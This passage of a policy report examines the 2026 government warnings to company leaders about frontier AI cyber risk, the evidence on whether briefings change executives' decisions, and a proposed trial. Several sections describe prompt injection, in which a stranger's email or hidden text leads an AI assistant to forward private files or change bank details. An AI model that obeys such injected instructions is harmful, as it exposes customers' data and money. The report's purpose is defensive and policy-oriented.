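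Groups have since taken demonstrations to Capitol Hill, where the audience is closer to the people who write the rules. Attendance is a poor measure of their effect, because visitors choose to come and are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and even an impressed visitor may do nothing afterwards. The organisers could learn more by asking each visitor, before and after the demonstration, what would stop an email from making an AI assistant send out someone else's file. They could also check later whether the visitors' questions to officials had changed.

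The choice of example also matters, because a chatbot that gives away a made-up credit card number is memorable but doesn't bear on any decision a legislator has to make. Many legislators' offices receive thousands of letters from constituents about debts, illnesses and immigration cases, and an assistant that sorts them would be an obvious purchase. A member who watched one of those letters make the assistant forward another constituent's medical history could use what she saw to decide whether her own office should use one, and to question the next minister who announces a similar system.

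## The warnings that governments gave company heads in 2026

Between April and August 2026, governments and regulators in five English-speaking countries warned company heads about AI and security in letters, public statements and private meetings. This was probably the largest attempt so far to brief leaders on the subject. It began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April but kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most of the warnings were about what attackers could do with a model like that, and almost none explained how someone might attack the AI that a company itself ran.

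### Five bank chiefs at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs among them. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. His bank perhaps needed the warning least, since Anthropic had already chosen it as one of the few companies allowed to use Mythos to look for flaws in important software.

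Little is known about what the bankers heard. Unnamed sources told reporters that the officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them" (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published an account, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone demonstrated an attack or discussed the banks' own AI systems.

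Anthropic's published examples give some idea of the danger to a bank. In one test, the company's security team used AI to compromise an ordinary web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site the victim was using, such as a bank's.

Canadian officials and bank executives held a similar meeting that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning one.

### Letters to boards

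On 15 April, Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, its security minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They reported that the government's AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyberattacks than any model it had already assessed. The institute also estimated that the abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

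The ministers asked any board that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at its next meeting, and regularly after that, using the government's code on cyber governance. They asked companies to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate in basic security, and to aim to require it of their suppliers. They also asked companies to follow the NCSC's advice and join Early Warning, its free service that tells organisations about possible attacks. The ministers wrote that these were the same measures that protect against traditional threats.

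A week later, Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, sent operators of essential services a letter titled *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). She told them to assess the risks from "frontier" (the most advanced) models and to expect Ofcom to ask about their progress. She cited the same institute's evaluation, but described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. An executive who received both letters could reasonably have been unsure how large the improvement was.

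The Australian regulator APRA wrote to banks, insurers and pension funds on 30 April. It had reviewed firms' own use of AI before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it could warn them about their own systems as well as about attackers. APRA said in a June speech that it had reviewed 11 firms. It wanted firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools, control what AI agents do, and keep people involved in high-risk decisions. It also wanted them to have a workable way to continue critical operations without the AI that supports them. APRA proposed no additional requirements "at this stage", but in the letter it threatened enforcement against firms that managed these risks badly.

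APRA's letter stands out because it names prompt injection, but the term appears only after the signature, in an attachment for executives such as chief risk officers and CISOs. The part about boards mentions unpredictable models and dependence on suppliers.

ASIC, which regulates Australian companies and financial services, followed on 8 May. Its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) lists twelve steps, including prompt patching, regular reviews of staff access and closer management of suppliers. ASIC wanted boards to look at test results and audit findings instead of relying on assurances. It also told firms to put the letter before their boards and risk committees. A law firm notes on Mondaq that this leaves an audit trail, so a director will find it hard to claim later that nobody warned her.

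In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms that their boards and senior managers should have "sufficient understanding" of frontier AI risks. They did not define "sufficient", and they said their statement summarised existing messages rather than setting new expectations.

The warning with the widest audience was *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), which the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, signed on 22 June. The agencies expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months, and told leaders to reduce their systems' exposure, patch faster, deal with obsolete systems, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point complained to Professional Security that such warnings offer organisations little guidance or support.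 His complaint is a little harsh, since the five actions are sensible, but the agencies gave each only a few sentences.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published guidance for boards, which included advice on managing an organisation's own use of AI (ASD and AICD, 2026). The two bodies also told boards to treat foreign ownership, control or influence over an AI supplier as a cyber risk, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. They gave no particular reason, but a company can lose an AI system it depends on without anyone attacking it. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, days after the company had extended access to organisations abroad, including some in Australia.

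### Nine roundtables

The Australian regulators also held nine in-person roundtables in June and July for more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, including banks, mortgage brokers and important suppliers. Some larger firms offered to share what they knew with smaller ones and later arranged workshops for them.

APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed*, published on 27 August 2026, summarises these discussions and adds questions for boards. Its most useful idea is that directors should make the hard decisions before an incident, such as who may shut a system down and which services to restore first. If directors would first debate these during an attack, the firm should treat that as a "priority gap". The home insurer could apply the same test to its email assistant.

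The regulators also wrote that the question for boards is "no longer whether entities understand frontier AI risk", but whether they can make decisions and recover quickly enough. That seems premature, because four months earlier APRA had found that many boards still lacked the technical literacy to challenge managers. Five days after the joint paper, APRA (2026) published notes on two June roundtables with the heads of pension funds. The notes record that directors' capability varied between organisations and that good education was a challenge. In its media release about the joint paper, ASIC used the more careful word "awareness". The evidence supports that word, because the people at the roundtables had clearly heard of the risk. But people can be aware of a risk without understanding it, and the regulators went straight from awareness to action.

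Mark Rigotti of the Australian Institute of Company Directors said he couldn't think of any director who ignored cybersecurity, but he worried that boards used to familiar threats might be preparing for the wrong thing, according to the institute's *How AI is forcing boards to rethink cyber readiness*.

### What each warning covered

| Source | Audience | Main request | On the AI that a firm runs |
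|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent and Powell | Heads of large US banks | Take precautions | Unknown |
| Kendall and Jarvis | All UK businesses | Discuss cyber risk, get certified, join Early Warning | Nothing |
| Black | UK operators of essential services | Assess the risks and follow NCSC advice | Nothing specific |
| APRA | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | Know enough about AI to challenge managers | Prompt injection, misuse of agents, insecure connections, reliance on one supplier |
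| ASIC | Australian financial firms | Take twelve basic steps and show evidence | Little, beyond a pointer to APRA's letter |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | UK financial firms | Understand frontier AI risks and fix flaws faster | Nothing specific |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Leaders in every industry | Take five basic steps | One ambiguous line |
| APRA and ASIC | Australian financial firms | Make and test crisis decisions in advance | Unintended actions by agents, with links to guidance |

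The agencies' prediction that "new and previously unknown vulnerabilities will emerge" as AI systems evolve is ambiguous. They may have meant flaws in AI systems or flaws that AI systems will find in other software, but their five actions apply in either case.

Suppose the home insurer's chief executive had read everything public in the table. Some of the advice would protect her email assistant if she thought to apply it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend limiting who can reach critical systems and reviewing permissions regularly. If her CISO reviewed the assistant's permissions as he would a user's, he would find that it can open every customer's record. But she could easily take "who" to mean only employees, and a review of employees' accounts would miss the assistant.

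Some of the other advice would mislead her if she applied it to the assistant. Kendall and Jarvis were right that basic security helps against criminals who use AI. But even if the insurer held the certificate and installed every patch on the day it appeared, the assistant might still follow instructions in a stranger's email, because no patch removes that weakness. ASIC wrote that frontier models did not bring "entirely new categories of risk". That is defensible for the threat from attackers, which is what ASIC meant, but false for a company that has just connected a language model to its mailbox.

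Following the warnings could add a weakness, because ASIC and the Five Eyes agencies encourage companies to use AI in their own defence. A defensive tool that examines suspicious emails reads text that attackers wrote. If it can also quarantine messages or change settings, a successful prompt injection could do serious damage. By August APRA and ASIC were warning that badly governed defensive AI "introduces new risks", but neither ASIC's letter in May nor the Five Eyes statement in June had included such a caution.

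If she had read APRA's attachment, she could name an attack that would work on the assistant but wouldn't have worked on the old mail system. Even then, she couldn't explain how a line of hidden text leads to a changed bank account, or say which permission to withdraw, because none of these documents traces an attack from start to finish. The agencies knew how to write about this, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had produced detailed guidance on AI agents. APRA and ASIC linked to it in an appendix.

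The emphasis on attackers is still easy to defend, since any company can become a target and a two-page letter to every business in the country has to leave something out. The letters worked as general warnings, but they did not give leaders what they needed before approving an AI assistant.

### Looking for an effect

The number of Cyber Essentials certificates is the best available measure of whether British companies did as the ministers asked. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which the security company CyberSmart compiled from government data, gives quarterly figures that can be used to calculate growth.

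| Quarter | All certificates | Change on a year earlier | New certificates, without renewals | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 10,786 | +23% | 3,037 | +40% |
| October–December 2025 | 11,383 | +16% | 2,907 | +19% |
| January–March 2026 | 12,336 | +23% | 3,271 | +30% |
| April–June 2026 | 11,642 | +17% | 3,187 | +29% |

Certificates rose 17% between April and June, the quarter of the letter, compared with average growth of about 21% over the previous three quarters. At the earlier rate there would have been about 12,000 certificates, nearly 400 more than there were. New certificates, which a letter seems more likely to affect than renewals, also grew slightly more slowly than in the quarter before.

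The letter is unlikely to have put 400 organisations off. The scheme introduced stricter requirements on 27 April. According to Forensic Control (2026), an applicant now fails automatically if it has not turned on a second proof of identity at login for every cloud service that offers one. Some companies may have hurried to certify in March under the old rules, and others may have failed in May. The letter also arrived two weeks into the quarter, and a company that started preparing in April might not have finished by June.

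Other pressures also raised the number of Cyber Essentials certificates. In October 2025, ministers had already written to the heads of the largest listed companies, asking them to require the certificate across their supply chains. In *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asked all its industry partners to reach, by the end of 2026, a level that requires Cyber Essentials. Over the year to June, about 29% of certificates followed a requirement from a customer, regulator, insurer or similar body.

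Applicants also give a reason for applying. The reason closest to the ministers' appeal, "to generally improve our security", accounted for 32% of certificates in spring 2025 and 30% in spring 2026. If the letter had persuaded many companies, that share would probably have risen, although some of them may have ticked "to give confidence to our Customers" instead.

Even a big jump in the next quarter's figures would not show that the letter worked, because at about the same time the same companies were reading about Mythos in the newspapers, hearing from security firms that wanted their business, and perhaps suffering attacks. The letter was open to everyone, so there is no group of companies that didn't get it. The government could still have created a useful comparison, without delaying anyone's warning, by posting a personal reminder to a random half of companies a few weeks later. Registrations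 for Early Warning would have been a good outcome to compare, since the service is free and a board could approve it in minutes.

The certificate is also a poor measure of what leaders understand about AI. It covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access and protection against malware. A company could pass all five parts while its AI assistant had far more access than it needed.

Ministers have had little success with a more demanding request. A company that signs the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) promises to put every board member through the NCSC's governance training within three months and every year after that, and to register for Early Warning. When the government launched the pledge in July, 70 organisations had signed it. Fewer than 15 of them were among the 350 largest listed companies, at most 4% of that group, according to The Record's *UK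 cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms*. Ministers had written personally to the chair and chief executive of each of those 350 companies eight months earlier. A company can do everything in the pledge without signing it, and its lawyers may prefer that, so more companies may be taking these steps than have signed.

Participants at the roundtables told Australian regulators that directors had become more engaged, and many thought the turning point was Anthropic's own post about Mythos. This suggests that the supplier's post did at least as much as the official letters to get boards' attention, although the letters may have kept the subject on the agenda. Board agendas after May are weak evidence of directors' interest, because ASIC had told firms to put its letter on them.

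APRA and ASIC name a better kind of evidence, that frontier AI has "influenced governance, risk appetite or investment decisions". Asking for this is close to asking leaders what they refused, changed or paid for. But the regulators' paper doesn't report how many of the 380 organisations could show such evidence, or how much any of them had spent. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects the regulators to ask for this evidence in future, so they may eventually publish figures.

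### A warning with no published record

The bank meeting has attracted criticism of its procedure. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, made the case in Notice & Comment, in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. He objects that the meeting produced no rules, no written record and no public statement, yet may still have legal consequences for the banks. (Strictly, outsiders know only that nobody has published a record.)

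Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware can be personally liable if they ignore clear signs of a central risk. If one of the five banks suffers a serious breach next year, shareholders could argue that the warning from the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve was such a sign, though no court has decided whether it would be. Investors could also claim that the bank's public filings left out a material risk that its chief executive had heard about at the Treasury. Shah adds that the Federal Trade Commission judges whether a company's security was reasonable partly by what the company knew. In each dispute, both sides would have to reconstruct the warning from memories and press reports.

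He wants the financial regulators and CISA to set out in advance when they would call such a meeting and who must attend, including energy and healthcare companies. The officials would send everyone a written summary soon afterwards. Each company would pass it to its board's risk committee and record what it decided to do. The summary could stay confidential under existing protections for bank supervision.

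Bessent and Powell had good reasons to move quickly and privately. The executives were already in Washington, and agreeing on a text first could have taken days. If the officials discussed unrepaired flaws, publishing the details would have helped attackers. News that the government was worried about particular banks might have frightened their customers. A chief executive may also admit a weakness in a private meeting that she would never put in a document a court might read.

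Shah acknowledges some of this, agreeing that written records can come out in lawsuits and limit what regulators can do later. But he replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions of what the meeting required, which the officials can't correct.

He is right about the summary, because the arguments for speed and secrecy don't apply to a confidential page sent a week later. The remaining objection is that officials who expect a judge to read the page will write it cautiously, and it might end up as general as the open letters. But without a summary, the directors of each bank depend on what one executive remembers and chooses to pass on. The home insurer's record of its briefing set out the attack, the possible loss and the decisions in eight or nine sentences, and a summary of that length could have helped the banks' directors.

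## Whether knowledge, training and demonstrations change leaders' decisions

Governments warned company heads about AI for much of 2026 but set up no comparison that could show whether the warnings worked. Researchers do not seem to have published any trial that showed executives how an attacker could exploit an AI system and then recorded what the executives did about it. Existing studies partly answer two easier questions: whether companies with better-informed leaders suffer fewer breaches, and whether a lesson or a demonstration changes what people do.

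*Think First, Verify Always* (2025) reports the closest trial on AI. In May 2025 its researchers recruited 151 American adults and gave about half of them a three-minute lesson on AI-enabled threats. Everyone then took the same 18-question test, which included spotting phishing emails that AI might have written. According to *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people who had taken the lesson got 65.3% right and the others 57.4%, a difference of about one and a half questions.

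Even a very short lesson can teach something. But the participants weren't executives, and the lesson was about attacks that use AI. The researchers also built the lesson and the test around the same five principles. The largest gain was in ethical reasoning. Participants could choose the right answer without delaying a launch or giving up a feature, while the home insurer's chief executive would have to do one or the other.

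### Companies whose chief executives know technology

*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021) examined whether companies whose top executives had a background in IT had fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017. Companies whose chief executives had such a background reported fewer breaches. This result is consistent with informed leaders making safer decisions, but also with safer companies hiring such leaders.

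Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 of 1,000 companies take technology seriously and have a 4% chance of a breach each year, while the other 500 have an 8% chance. Boards choose a chief executive with an IT background at 30% of the serious companies and 10% of the others. The 200 companies with such chief executives would have 10 breaches a year, or 5%, and the other 800 would have 50, or 6.25%. The first group's breach rate would be a fifth lower even if its chief executives had made no difference. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but they can't easily adjust for how seriously a board took technology before it appointed the chief executive.

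Counts of reported breaches are also hard to interpret. In an earlier conference paper, *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017) studied a sample of companies from the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies, from 2005 to 2013 and found nearly the opposite. Companies whose chief executives had IT expertise were more likely to report a breach, which they attributed to better detection. Companies whose chief financial officers had IT expertise were less likely to report one, which they attributed to better prevention. Both explanations are reasonable, but a company may report no breaches either because it prevents them or because it never notices them, and a count of reported breaches doesn't show which.

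Companies could become safer and still report more breaches. Suppose a group of companies suffers ten breaches, discovers half of them and reports those five. Better-informed leaders might prevent two of the ten and improve monitoring enough to discover three-quarters of the remaining eight. The group would then report six.

In a newer study with the same limits, *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, Li, Krause and Withers (2026) examined Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. A chief executive's IT experience was associated with a lower chance of a breach in the larger companies, compared with the smaller ones. The same was true of board links to technology firms, and each seemed to strengthen the other. One possible reason for the difference is that large companies have the resources to act on what their leaders know. That would fit the argument that many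 organisations lack the means rather than the knowledge, although even the smaller companies in a Fortune 500 sample are very large.

These studies are modest evidence that expertise helps. The survey in which optimistic CISOs also rated their leaders more highly is no stronger evidence, because contentment could explain both answers. Even if expertise prevents breaches, it comes from years of work in technology. An hour with the CISO might give the insurer's chief executive the one fact she needs about her email assistant, but it won't give her the expertise of the executives in these studies. The studies' data also end before companies began connecting language models to their mailboxes.

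### Experienced managers in a security game

An experiment can avoid the problem of who hires whom by giving everyone the same company to run. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017; final version with Siegel and Madnick, 2019) did this with a computer game. Players managed an imaginary company for five years. At the start and after each year, they chose how much of the IT budget to spend on preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them, up to 5% on each. Spending reduced profits immediately, but the protection took time to build up, so players who waited for the first attack before investing were too late. The player with the highest total profit won an award.

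The players were 38 professionals from a cybersecurity conference, with an average of 15 years' experience, and 29 master's students with none. Five attacks always came at the same times in the first round, but their timing and severity were random in the second. Each round lasted ten minutes, and players could restart the game as often as they liked.

The professionals did no better than the students in either round, judging by each player's best result. But with so few players, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations.

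The game also removed most of the incentives that lead real executives to neglect security. Every loss fell on the player's own company, and nobody could collect a bonus and leave before the attacks came. Results still varied widely, so at least in the game, some people spent badly because they misjudged the problem. This suggests that a lack of incentives is not the only reason leaders fail to act.

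Jalali also concludes that the professionals learned from repeated play, because those who completed more runs achieved better best results. The correlations were 0.35 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, both statistically significant. The students' correlations were slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34. Jalali does not mark these as significant, although a standard test on 29 people would put 0.39 just past the usual threshold. Both groups' correlations could also arise without any learning, since the best of twelve attempts will usually beat the best of six even if the player chooses at random.

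There is better reason to doubt that whatever they learned carried over. The six professionals who improved fastest in the first round fell sharply in the rankings when the attacks became unpredictable. Some fall was inevitable, since people at the top of a ranking have little room to rise, but the top six students fell much less. Some professionals seem to have learned when those particular attacks came rather than how to prepare for attacks in general.

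This matters for tabletop exercises, in which leaders rehearse their response to an incident. The insurer's executives might imagine that its email assistant has begun sending out customers' files at 2 a.m., and decide who switches it off and who tells the customers. There seems to be no trial comparing organisations whose leaders have rehearsed like this with those whose leaders haven't, so Jalali's game is the closest evidence available. If its result also applies to tabletop exercises, a group that rehearses one script several times will get good at that script but may not get better at handling other incidents. Changing the incident each time would be a sensible precaution.

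Exercises also differ from vulnerability briefings in their timing, because participants practise responding to a failure after the chief executive has decided what the assistant may open. An exercise could still change that decision if somebody asks why the assistant could reach the files, or if the group discovers that nobody knows how to switch it off. An organiser could easily check for such a change by comparing the assistant's permissions before and after the exercise.

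### Phishing training at a hospital system

Most of the good evidence on security training concerns employees rather than leaders, and it is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to over 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Employees who clicked on the link in one of these emails saw an error message if they were in a randomly chosen control group, or some form of training if they were in one of four other groups.

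On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Failure rates depended far more on the email. In the control group, 1.6% fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about the vacation policy. The trained groups did about as badly on the vacation message. Employees who had recently finished the compulsory annual course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months earlier.

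One reason is that few employees engaged with the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues point out that people who finish the training may differ to begin with from those who don't.

Earlier research is more mixed. Ho and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which training worked well, probably because volunteers spent several minutes on it. But a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees at one large company found that training made people slightly more likely to fail phishing tests. A later study by the same researchers found that training worked no better than an email warning about the consequences of failing again, so people may have needed a reminder more than an explanation.

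None of this carries over easily to a chief executive approving an AI system. An employee has to make the right choice every time, quickly, while someone is deceiving her. The chief executive makes a few decisions with her advisers in the room, and software can then enforce them. If an attacker sends a phishing email to 1,000 employees and training cuts the share who click from 10% to 8.3%, 83 people still click. But if the insurer's chief executive withdraws the assistant's permission to change bank details, no email can make the assistant change them. A briefing that persuaded only one executive in ten to do this would be well worth an hour of each executive's time.

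She is also more likely to pay attention, because she can't close a briefing from the CISO after seven seconds. In that respect, a briefing is more like the laboratory studies than the hospital study.

The findings on how quickly people forget training do carry over to leaders. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which employees' scores on security quizzes had returned to their old level after four or five months, and one in which the benefit had gone after a month. It would therefore make sense to brief leaders just before they approve a system. If the insurer's chief executive takes a course each January, she might remember little of it in October, when the head of customer service asks to let the assistant issue refunds.

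### Telling people about flaws they can fix

Two German trials come closer to a leader's decision, because their participants were responsible for a system and had to decide whether to change it. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) reports the larger trial, which involved websites that used Google Analytics, a visitor-counting tool, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. A German court had recently ruled against a website owner for this omission. The researchers wrote to randomly chosen groups of the 4,594 owners, varying who sent the message, whether it came by email or post, and whether it mentioned privacy, the law or possible fines.

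Over about two months, 9.2% of the owners who received no message fixed the problem, compared with 33.9% of those who received an email about privacy from computer scientists and 76.3% of those who received a letter about the law from legal researchers.

Both sides of the argument about leaders can find support in this trial. Telling owners about the problem seems to have persuaded roughly another quarter of them to fix it, so ignorance was part of the cause. In a survey afterwards, 19.5% of those who replied hadn't known that their website used Google Analytics. But the best letter persuaded a further 42%, presumably mostly because it gave them a legal reason to act and looked trustworthy. The sender, the medium and the argument all differed between the two groups, so the trial can't show exactly how much each contributed to this second gain. The researchers also mentioned fines by mistake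 in every reminder letter from the legal group.

The repair was unusually easy, since owners had to change only one setting. Maass and colleagues chose the problem partly because nobody had a reason to leave it unfixed. The insurer's chief executive, by contrast, would have to postpone a launch by four weeks. Knowledge probably has the most effect on decisions that require little sacrifice, such as withdrawing a permission that nobody uses. The researchers also left out public bodies because the fines did not apply to them, so the result is weaker evidence about agency heads than about company directors.

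The other trial, *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021), tested whether describing a concrete attack persuades people more than a bare warning, which is very close to the central claim for vulnerability briefings. It included 1,359 operators of German websites that were accidentally exposing information, some of whom got no message at first. Two of the four kinds of message explained how somebody could use the exposed information in an attack, and the other two only named the problem. Letters again worked better than emails, by up to 25 percentage points. But describing an attack did not help, and in some cases it seems to have made operators less likely to fix the problem.

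The researchers found this counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that operators often distrust unexpected messages about security, and a stranger's description of an attack can look like a threat or a sales pitch. Most of the websites also had a fairly minor fault, a forgotten page that listed details of the server's software, so a full description may have convinced some operators that they had little to worry about. If so, those operators learned from the example, and their decision to do nothing was perhaps reasonable.

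A CISO who demonstrates an attack on the company's own system would have less of the first problem, because the chief executive knows him and can ask questions, but he could still have the second. The result is a good reason not to assume that an example will always work better than a plain statement of the risk. There is also little sign of a trial that compares a concrete case with statistics among executives.

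### Frightening people and giving them something to do

A demonstration that ends with a thief collecting a customer's £3,000 is meant to alarm people a little. Health researchers have studied such "fear appeals" for decades, for instance in campaigns against smoking. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, with over 27,000 participants, to test whether a more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour closer to what it recommended.

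The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which is small but useful. It means that about 61% of people who saw a frightening message would score above the average of those who didn't. Some messages worked better than others.

| Message | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assures people that they can act, or that acting will work | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
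| Recommends something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends something people must keep doing | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

Both comparisons favour briefings like the insurer's, which ended with decisions that the executives could make on the spot and, in most cases, had to make only once. Phishing training, by contrast, requires employees to be careful every day. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no benefit in making a moderately frightening message more frightening, although only 21 samples tested this. The CISO can therefore present the £900,000 figure without warning that the insurer could go bankrupt.

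Messages changed behaviour most clearly when they stressed both that the harm was serious and that it could happen to the reader. Messages that stressed only the seriousness had no clear effect on behaviour. For example, "Attackers have stolen data through AI assistants" stresses only the seriousness, while "This email changed a customer's record in our own test system this morning" stresses both.

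These results call for caution, partly because nobody randomly assigned papers to include reassuring messages, so the papers that did may have differed from the others in other ways. University students made up well over half of the samples, and most of the messages were about health. In about 80% of the samples, people answered within a day of seeing the message. An executive who at first intends to delay a launch may feel differently after the head of customer service explains the consequences.

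Later work suggests that this last problem is serious. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 papers, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the papers measured what people did, and it found that the frightening version of a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

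Experts also disagree about whether fear works. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the 2015 analysis with one from 2013, which covered only six studies and found that a threat had some effect only when people felt able to do something about it. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back several decades and mentions the objection that frightened people become defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear backfired on average, but it has backfired in individual studies. In one experiment, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children meant to encourage vaccination instead strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

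Both sides agree that people respond better to a threat when they know what to do about it. That gives the insurer a reason to spend as much of the hour on the decisions as on the attack.

### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test vulnerability briefings directly, and the trial would not have to be large. They would recruit organisations about to approve an AI system connected to their mail or records, then randomly assign each one to receive a vulnerability briefing or a standard risk report. Six months later, they would count how many in each group had commissioned adversarial testing of the system. They should randomise organisations rather than individual executives, because colleagues would discuss the briefing with each other.

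One recent survey found that 29% of organisations had carried out such testing. Suppose that 29% of the organisations with a risk report would do it within six months, and that a briefing would raise the share to 50%. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's "power") and at most a 5% chance of finding one by luck when none exists. These choices give the multipliers 0.84 and 1.96. The average of the two shares is 39.5%, so each group needs

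*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.395 × 0.605) + 0.84 × √(0.29 × 0.71 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² ÷ (0.50 − 0.29)²

The expression in square brackets is 1.355 + 0.567 = 1.922. Its square is 3.69, and dividing that by 0.0441 gives about 84 organisations in each group, or 168 in total. If one in seven dropped out, the researchers would need to start with about 100 in each group.

The number depends heavily on the two shares, neither of which anybody knows.

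| Share testing after a risk report | Share testing after a briefing | Organisations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 50% | 84 |
| 35% | 50% | 170 |
| 29% | 40% | 292 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |

A rise of 21 percentage points is optimistic because most training achieves little. The 29% is also a doubtful starting point because it covers organisations that had tested an AI system at any time, and the share that would commission a new test within six months could be much lower. A pilot with 20 or 30 organisations would give a better estimate before anyone paid for the full trial.

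Both groups should spend an hour with their CISO, hear about the same system, and receive the same list of possible decisions with the same prices. Otherwise the briefed group might test more only because the briefing told them that testing was available. However, the list alone may persuade some organisations in the comparison group to test. If it raised the share that tested to 35%, the trial would need twice as many organisations to detect the effect of a briefing that raised the share to 50%.

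Researchers shouldn't rely on executives' own accounts of what they did. An assessor who doesn't know which group an organisation is in could check for a signed contract for an external test, or a written plan and a named tester for an internal one. Organisations whose leaders skip the briefing should still count as briefed, because busy or sceptical leaders are the most likely to skip it and excluding them would skew the comparison.

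**The main count would miss some good decisions.** A chief executive might respond to the briefing by removing the assistant's access to bank details, and then see no need for an expensive test. This would count as a failure, though it may be the best decision in the trial. The researchers should therefore also compare each assistant's planned permissions with those it has at launch. They could then send the same harmless test emails to every assistant and record what an attacker could have reached. Counting actual breaches would be more convincing but is hardly practical, because detecting a fall in the share of organisations breached each year from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 organisations in each group.

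Measuring what the chief executives know would help to explain the result. A week after the meeting, an interviewer could ask each chief executive the earlier question about another customer's file and check the answer against the assistant's permissions. The question might prompt her to order a test, so the researchers should ask it at only half of the organisations in each group at that stage. They could ask everyone at six months, after counting the tests.

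A follow-up after eighteen months would show whether the briefing had a lasting effect, because by then many of the organisations will have given their assistant a new permission or bought another AI system. The briefing taught leaders something general if they reopened the decision when somebody asked to let the assistant issue refunds. If they tested the first assistant but approved the next one on the supplier's word, their learning was about as limited as that of the professionals in Jalali's study who did well only when the attacks were predictable.

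The trial also has to check whether leaders who pay more attention to AI neglect other security work. A CISO with a fixed budget might pay for adversarial testing by postponing repairs to the customer website, which could leave the insurer worse off. The researchers could record how long each organisation takes to install critical patches, whether it has tested its backups, and how many former employees still have working accounts. With 84 organisations in each group, they would probably notice if one of these measures got much worse but could miss a small change, so they should report the margin of error with any reassuring result.

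Some leaders will object to being in the group that sees no attack. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) defends a similar delay in a trial that told companies about flaws in online advertising. Its researchers told the control group only at the end, and argued that no less risky design could have shown whether the notices caused the repairs. A delay is easier to justify here, because the comparison group would get a proper risk report at the start and the briefing after six months (or eighteen, if the organisations agree to wait for the follow-up). If the test emails show that an assistant is about to expose customers' files, the researchers should tell the organisation immediately, whichever group it is in.

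Information may also spread between the groups. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that participants can learn about each other through social media or a shared service provider, and that people may behave differently if they know they are in an experiment. Organisations that use the same AI supplier or security consultancy should therefore go into the same group where possible. The researchers can't hide the trial from leaders who must agree to take part, but they can describe it as a study of how organisations approve AI systems without revealing which meeting they expect to work better.

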